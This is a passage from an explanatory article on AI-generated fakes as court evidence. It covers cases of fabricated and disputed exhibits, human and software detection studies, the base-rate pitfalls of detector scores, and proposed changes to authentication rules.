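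Other exhibits had cruder faults. In a picture from a doorbell camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. The couple said that one set of messages came from Instagram and another from a Zoom chat, but both had the same menu bar. Kolakowski found the contradictions without an expert. Berman compares the case with *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* (2021), in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji that appeared in a harassing text message she offered as evidence.

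On 9 September 2025 the judge dismissed the lawsuit with prejudice, so the couple cannot bring it again. They had contested her provisional ruling but did not attend the hearing. She thought a fine would be too lenient, and that excluding the proven fakes would be "effectively toothless" because she and the defendants might miss other fakes. She decided against referring the couple to prosecutors, which she considered too severe and an inadequate remedy.

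Kolakowski had admitted that she could not test the other exhibits she suspected, but because she dismissed the case, she did not have to decide whether they were real. A judge who doubts one exhibit, and has no proven fake among the others, can't avoid that decision by dismissing the case.

Capra called the Haas video one of the worst deepfakes ever. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* compares it with a much more plausible version that the organisation CivAI made with a popular consumer program. That version would have given Kolakowski fewer reasons to question it.

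### Fakes in state courts

The same article describes a Florida woman who was arrested for violating a protective order and spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. "No one verified the evidence," she said. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. According to Brinsa, a Virginia judge told Law.com that family cases have become a hotbed of fabricated images. These accounts don't show how common fakes are, but they come from the kind of court that the federal survey left out.

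Insurers may see fakes before courts do, since many disputes begin with an insurance claim. In an article that Capra included in his memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel cites a British loss-adjusting firm that reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023. These documents were only suspected of being fake, and without the number the firm started from, the rise could mean very few fakes or a great many.

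Pfefferkorn said that she knew of no lawyer who had knowingly offered a deepfake, and that the few known attempts came from people representing themselves. She thinks this may be because lawyers who knowingly present false evidence risk their licences. This is plausible, but it does not cover lawyers whose clients deceive them. The Texas prosecutors had the same professional duties, and an informant's forgery still led to an indictment.

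### Genuine recordings called fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend", according to Law360's *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is a Deepfake. Now What*. In court, a party that calls a damaging recording fake may hope to keep it out of evidence, or at least to make the other side pay to prove it is genuine.

In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was authentic. Tesla refused, according to Mitchell, because Musk is famous and people might make deepfakes of him. Tesla could have asked Musk, its own chief executive, whether he had said those things. The judge objected that, by Tesla's reasoning, any celebrity could "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deepfake".

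Tesla raised only the possibility of fakery, but a party that can afford an expert can offer more. In *Valenti v. Dfinity*, the defence tried to disqualify the plaintiff's lawyer over statements caught on video. The plaintiff responded with an expert report alleging that the videos were deepfakes, but the judge sided with the defence. Under draft Rule 901(c), such a report might be enough to make the other side prove the videos authentic.

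Defendants have also raised the possibility of fakery in prosecutions over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. At Guy Reffitt's trial, his lawyer did not object when prosecutors introduced a video of Reffitt at the riot, but later asked an FBI agent whether somebody might have used AI to manipulate it. Prosecutors objected, and the lawyer could not give the judge any support for the theory, but the judge allowed the questions. The jury convicted Reffitt. Law360 reports that another defendant, Joshua Doolin, refused before his trial to concede that open-source videos were authentic. Defendants are entitled to make prosecutors prove that their evidence is authentic, so a refusal like Doolin's is not necessarily a claim that anything is fake.

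An unsupported claim did succeed at Kyle Rittenhouse's trial in Wisconsin. Prosecutors wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad, and the defence said that Apple's zoom function used AI to alter the picture. The judge required the prosecution to prove through an expert that zooming would not change the underlying footage. It had no expert ready, so it could not zoom in. The defence was right that enlarging a picture creates new pixels, but it had no evidence that these would mislead anyone about what the video showed.

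Even a failed claim of fakery can be expensive to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, the plaintiff accused a casino and the police of inserting speech into their footage, and asked for a penalty for spoliation, the destruction or alteration of evidence. He therefore had to prove that the footage had more likely than not been altered, but the defendants still provided a sworn statement and an expert report. The accusation cost almost nothing to make, while an expert report can cost thousands of dollars.

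A rejected claim of fakery is not necessarily false, and because the truth of so many claims remains unknown, nobody can reliably count the false ones. In *USA v. Khalilian*, the defence argued that a recording of threats might be a deepfake, and prosecutors proposed to call a witness who knew the defendant's voice. The judge said, "That's probably enough to get it in." That may have been right under the low standard for admitting evidence, but it did not establish who was speaking. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a man alleged that the state had convicted him with body-camera footage manipulated by AI. The federal court never decided whether the footage was real, because it found that some of his claims were too late and that he should have brought others in a different kind of proceeding.

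### Whether the claim works

The main experiments on the liar's dividend concern politicians, not trials. In the *American Political Science Review*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno reported five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They presented real political scandals and varied how the politician responded. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

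These findings are mildly reassuring about cases like Reffitt's, in which jurors could watch video of the riot, but less so about text messages, which people have long known how to fake. The experiments also predate consumer programs that can make a convincing video from a typed description, so people may now be more willing to believe that a video is fake.

The researchers measured support for a politician, whereas jurors have to decide what happened after hearing both sides. Cross-examination might also expose a false denial. But even a small effect could matter in an American criminal trial, because verdicts generally have to be unanimous and one juror with a reasonable doubt can prevent a conviction.

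### Existing limits on baseless claims

As *Peterson* shows, judges can exclude a general demonstration of how easy it is to fake text messages. It might have been useful if the defence had evidence that somebody with a grudge had faked the messages in that case. This approach is sensible because it requires a reason to doubt the particular item, but not proof that it is fake.

In *Lee v. City of Troy*, the court overturned a judgment because of what defence counsel had told the jury, but only after the plaintiff had lost at trial. Prosecutors cannot get that remedy after an acquittal because the Constitution bars a second trial for the same offence, so they need a ruling before the jury hears the claim.

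Reffitt's lawyer raised his theory through questions, and judges can also forbid questions that a lawyer has no good-faith basis for asking. Mitchell suggests that judges issue standing orders requiring a pretrial hearing on any deepfake allegation, and that they remind lawyers of the professional rule against raising issues without a basis in law and fact. That rule is weaker in criminal cases, because it lets defence lawyers make the prosecution prove every element of the offence. In civil cases, federal judges can also act against refusals like Tesla's. If a party unreasonably refuses to admit that an item is genuine, the judge can order that party to pay what the other side spent proving that it was.

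With these limits, the former wife could still testify that she never left the voicemail. Her testimony would be evidence about that particular message, and her lawyer could use it to argue that somebody cloned her voice.

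## Whether people and software can tell real recordings from fakes

Jurors who hear that argument will probably want to replay the voicemail and listen for anything artificial. The low standard for authentication is based on the assumption that this will help them. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested that assumption in *The Authentication Illusion*, an article whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog in November 2026.

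They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, people did slightly worse than if they had tossed a coin, and their mistakes depended on the medium:

| Medium | Accuracy | More common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
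| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |

Random guessing would get about half the answers right, so a lower score is surprising. People may notice real differences but misinterpret them, for example by taking steady, well-lit footage as a sign of AI. The choice of items may also explain the result. With so many participants, even a score of 49.5% could count as statistically below chance, but 28 items across four media is only seven each on average. If two of the genuine videos happened to look odd, most people would get them wrong, however many took part. The safer conclusion is that people were guessing.

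If jurors accept synthetic audio too readily and dismiss genuine video too readily, they will tend to believe a cloned voicemail and could acquit a man like Amyda, although his own jury did not. In that case, a general warning to distrust recordings would make jurors more accurate about audio but less accurate about video.

Legal training gave participants no advantage. This counts against Rebecca Delfino's expectation that judges would be better than jurors at telling whether a video is authentic.

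People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that people felt surest about the medium they judged least accurately. Doing the task made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how badly they had done. So a juror who insists that a recording is obviously fake is not much more likely to be right than one who is unsure.

### A clip without a case

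The study's participants judged each item in isolation, whereas jurors also hear who made a recording, who kept it and what that person stood to gain, and can discuss it with each other. Cheng wants factfinders to rely on this kind of information, so he could accept every result in the study and still want to keep Rule 901 as it is. The Sledgehammer files support his view, since a company's name showed that they were forged. So does the harassing text message, which contained an emoji that the plaintiff's phone could not display.

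But the study shows how much depends on that other information. If listening reveals nothing, a juror who thought the voicemail 30% likely to be genuine before hearing it should think the same afterwards. In a family dispute, there may be very little other evidence, and it may not be independent of the recording. In the doctored-video experiments, people who had watched a fake video signed statements saying they had seen the event themselves.

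### Tests with better scores

People have done better than chance in some other recent studies. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people listened to clips and marked each one real or fake. About half the clips were genuine, and the rest came from 138 systems that generate speech or convert one voice into another. Players correctly identified 71% of the fakes and 64% of the genuine clips. In a similar game in 2021, players correctly identified 73% of each.

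Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That may be so, but anyone who opens a game about spotting fakes is already on the lookout for them, and some of the genuine clips came from collections published after 2021. The average for fakes also hides a wide range. Players caught more than 75% of the clips from some older kinds of generator, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which a litigant with no technical skill would be likeliest to use. (Müller also works for one such company, Resemble AI.)

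Scores like these would help a court only a little. If a clip has a 50% chance of being genuine and the average player judges it genuine, the chance rises to about 69%, because the average player accepts 64% of genuine clips but also 29% of fakes. Players improved only slightly with practice, from 67% right in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, and they stopped improving after about twenty. The game also told them the right answer after every clip, which a court cannot do for jurors.

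The clips came from public collections, so the game did not test people who had known the supposed speaker for years, like the sister in the voicemail dispute. She might notice a phrase that the former wife would never use, but she might also be easier to fool because she expects to hear a familiar voice.

People did even better with video in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), in which 195 participants recognised 79% of genuine videos and 72% of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), which tested 80 people in person, hard-of-hearing and hearing participants both scored around 90% on fakes with only the sound altered.

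Other research has produced results closer to those of Wang and his colleagues. A 2024 meta-analysis that Müller and Choong cite pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% overall and 62% for audio. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake photographs of faces and finds that untrained people often performed near chance on good fakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes an experiment with political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance, even when researchers warned them or offered rewards.

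The scores probably vary so much because some fakes are much easier to spot than others. A forger in a lawsuit needs only one good clip and can throw away the failures, so the results for the hardest fakes are the most relevant to courts. The direction of the errors also varies. Wang and his colleagues found that people accepted too much synthetic audio and rejected too much genuine video. But players of the audio game were more inclined to reject genuine clips, and people in the video study were more likely to miss a deepfake than to reject a real video. Nobody has shown a stable bias that rule-makers could correct for.

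In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably tell news articles written by people from those written by six AI models. Being able to tell might not help a court decide whether a threatening message is authentic, because a man can type a false threat himself and put his former wife's name on it, or she can send a real one that a chatbot helped her write.

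### How detection software works

To build a detector, developers collect thousands of files that they know to be genuine or fake. They run a neural network on the files and adjust its internal numbers until it usually gives the fakes higher scores than the genuine ones. Then they choose a cut-off, and the program flags any file that scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

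Müller and Choong ran a detector of this kind on the same clips as their players. One part, Wav2Vec 2.0, turns the sound wave into features that describe the speech, and another, AASIST, uses them to classify the clip. The detector classified about 94.5% of the clips correctly, compared with 69% for the players. Its accuracy was above 99% on four of the ten families of speech generator. It fell to about 84% on generators that build speech piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence, and to about 85% on diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually refine it.

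A detector can lose accuracy on a new generator because it learns whatever separates the genuine training files from the fake ones. That might be a faint hiss that one company's generator leaves at high frequencies, and a newer generator may leave a different hiss or none. The detector can also learn a difference that has nothing to do with whether a recording is fake. If most of the genuine training files came from a recording studio, it may flag a genuine recording made in a kitchen. Müller and Choong say that detectors are known to generalise poorly to systems they were not trained on. Their own detector learned partly from public data, and the clips in the game came from published collections, so it may have done better there than it would on a recording from a stranger's phone.

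Compression also makes detectors less reliable. Messaging apps and websites shrink files by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, such as quiet sounds masked by louder ones or slight variations in colour. That detail is a good place to look for traces of a generator. Compression then adds new patterns to genuine and fake files alike, and a detector may mistake these for signs of AI. Voicemail is particularly difficult to check because traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, so a hiss at 8,000 hertz would be lost.

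Developers can retrain a detector on compressed files and on the output of new generators, but forgers can use detectors too. Suppose a program catches 90% of a generator's clips, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. A forger who keeps generating versions of a message will need ten attempts on average to get one past the program. If the other side then runs the same program in court, its failure to flag that clip is no evidence that the clip is real.

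A litigant who cannot afford an expert may ask a chatbot whether a recording is real. People are poor at telling real recordings from fakes. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that large language models can match people when given detailed forensic instructions, but that both remain behind specialised audiovisual detectors.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. If it flags a recording, it is tempting to conclude that the recording is 90% or 95% likely to be fake. The true figure depends on how common fakes are among the recordings that people run through the program. For 1,000 recordings:

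| Fakes among the 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Share of flagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | about 89% |

The detector's error rates are the same in both rows. When only 10 recordings are fake, it catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 genuine ones. A court that screened every exhibit would therefore accuse about 50 honest parties, each of whom might then have to pay for an expert. The detector is more useful in that court for clearing files, since only about one in 940 of those it passes is fake, compared with about one in 23 when 300 are fake.

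Nobody knows which row is closer to what any real court sees, and the proportion must also differ between kinds of evidence. But a judge can use a detector more sensibly if there is already some reason to doubt the recording. The judge in the voicemail dispute thinks there is a 70% chance the message is fake. If this detector flagged it, that chance would rise to about 98%. If the detector passed it, the chance that it was genuine would rise from 30% to about 80%, enough to admit it under either standard of proof.

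Those figures are right only if the error rates hold for voicemails. Suppose that on telephone audio the detector catches only 60% of fakes and flags 30% of genuine messages. A flag would then raise the chance of a fake from 70% to only about 82%. A pass would raise the chance that the message is genuine from 30% to only about 43%, so the judge would still exclude the message under the more-likely-than-not standard. A party relying on a detector should therefore have to show how it performs on files like the one in dispute, compressed in the same way.

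### A score of "86% likely fake"

Many detection programs give a score, such as "86% likely fake", instead of a simple flag. The score may not be a probability, because some programs just rescale the neural network's output to run from 0 to 100. A judge could easily take the number as the answer to the question she has to decide.

A developer can calibrate a detector's scores so that 86% of the test files with a score of 86 are fake. The calibration holds only when the mix of genuine and fake files is similar to the mix in the test. If half the test files were fake, a recording that scored 86 would have about a 6% chance of being fake in a court where 10 in 1,000 recordings are fake, and about a 72% chance where 300 in 1,000 are. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, a judge should admit the recording in the first court and exclude it in the second, unless other evidence changes the odds.

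Showing jurors a detector's score can also mislead them. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* notes that people and detectors tend to make different mistakes, so combining their judgments can improve accuracy, but that a misleading score can push people towards the wrong answer. The score is itself AI evidence, and Rule 702 should keep an untested detector's score from the jury if an expert presents it. That protection is weaker when the judge alone decides a preliminary question under Rule 104(a). She may then consider almost anything that is not privileged, so she needs to ask about error rates herself.

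Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a rule that would use detectors without depending on them. If the challenging party identifies a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI generated or materially altered an item, the offering party would have to prove to the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Technical screening, provenance, chain of custody and expert help would be routine parts of the inquiry, and no single tool would settle it. Because the inquiry begins only once there is a reason for doubt, courts would mostly use detectors where fakes are more common and a flag is more likely to be correct.

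The second step is the same as in draft Rule 901(c), but the first is easier to meet, since a basis for believing something need not be evidence from which a jury could find it. The former wife could probably meet it by swearing that she never left the voicemail and pointing out that her former husband has hours of recordings of her voice. This easier step suits the study's findings, because it makes little sense to demand proof of forgery from someone who has only the file when people cannot recognize a good forgery by ear. But a dishonest party with a plausible story could put the other side to the same expense. Many judges would apparently accept that risk, since many of those surveyed in January asked only for a good argument.

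### The acquittal of Jaxen Cole

In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole of two felony deepfake charges (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). The verdict might seem to show how hard it is to prove that a recording is fake. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the case as an example of the growing difficulty of proving that AI made something.

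The facts do not fit that description well. The Laconia Daily Sun reported before the trial that prosecutors accused Cole of posting police body-camera video with an officer's voice altered, so that the officer seemed to say things he had not said. The police had the original footage, so prosecutors could compare the two versions, but the department declined to release the original publicly while the case was pending. Cole's lawyer said that the video was satire or parody protected by the state and federal constitutions, and that legislators had never meant the law to cover it. She did not announce a defence that the video was real.

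Prosecutors did not have to prove that Cole had used AI either. The state's definition of a deepfake covers any digital alteration that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not, so an edit made with ordinary audio software would count. But prosecutors had to prove that he acted for a harmful purpose, such as embarrassing, harassing or defaming the officer. Jurors do not give reasons for a verdict, but they could have acquitted Cole because they thought the recording was a joke, even if they were certain the voice was fake.

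The statute also covers deepfakes that get the people they depict into legal trouble. In some cases, the offender must pay the depicted person's legal expenses and defence costs, according to the text published by the New Hampshire General Court. Such a case would better test whether a recording can be proved fake, because the depicted person would probably have no original footage to compare with it.

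An earlier acquittal in New Hampshire did not depend on detecting a fake either. Before the 2024 presidential primary, Steven Kramer arranged robocalls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged voters to stay at home. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports that he admitted creating the calls and told jurors he had meant them as a warning about AI.
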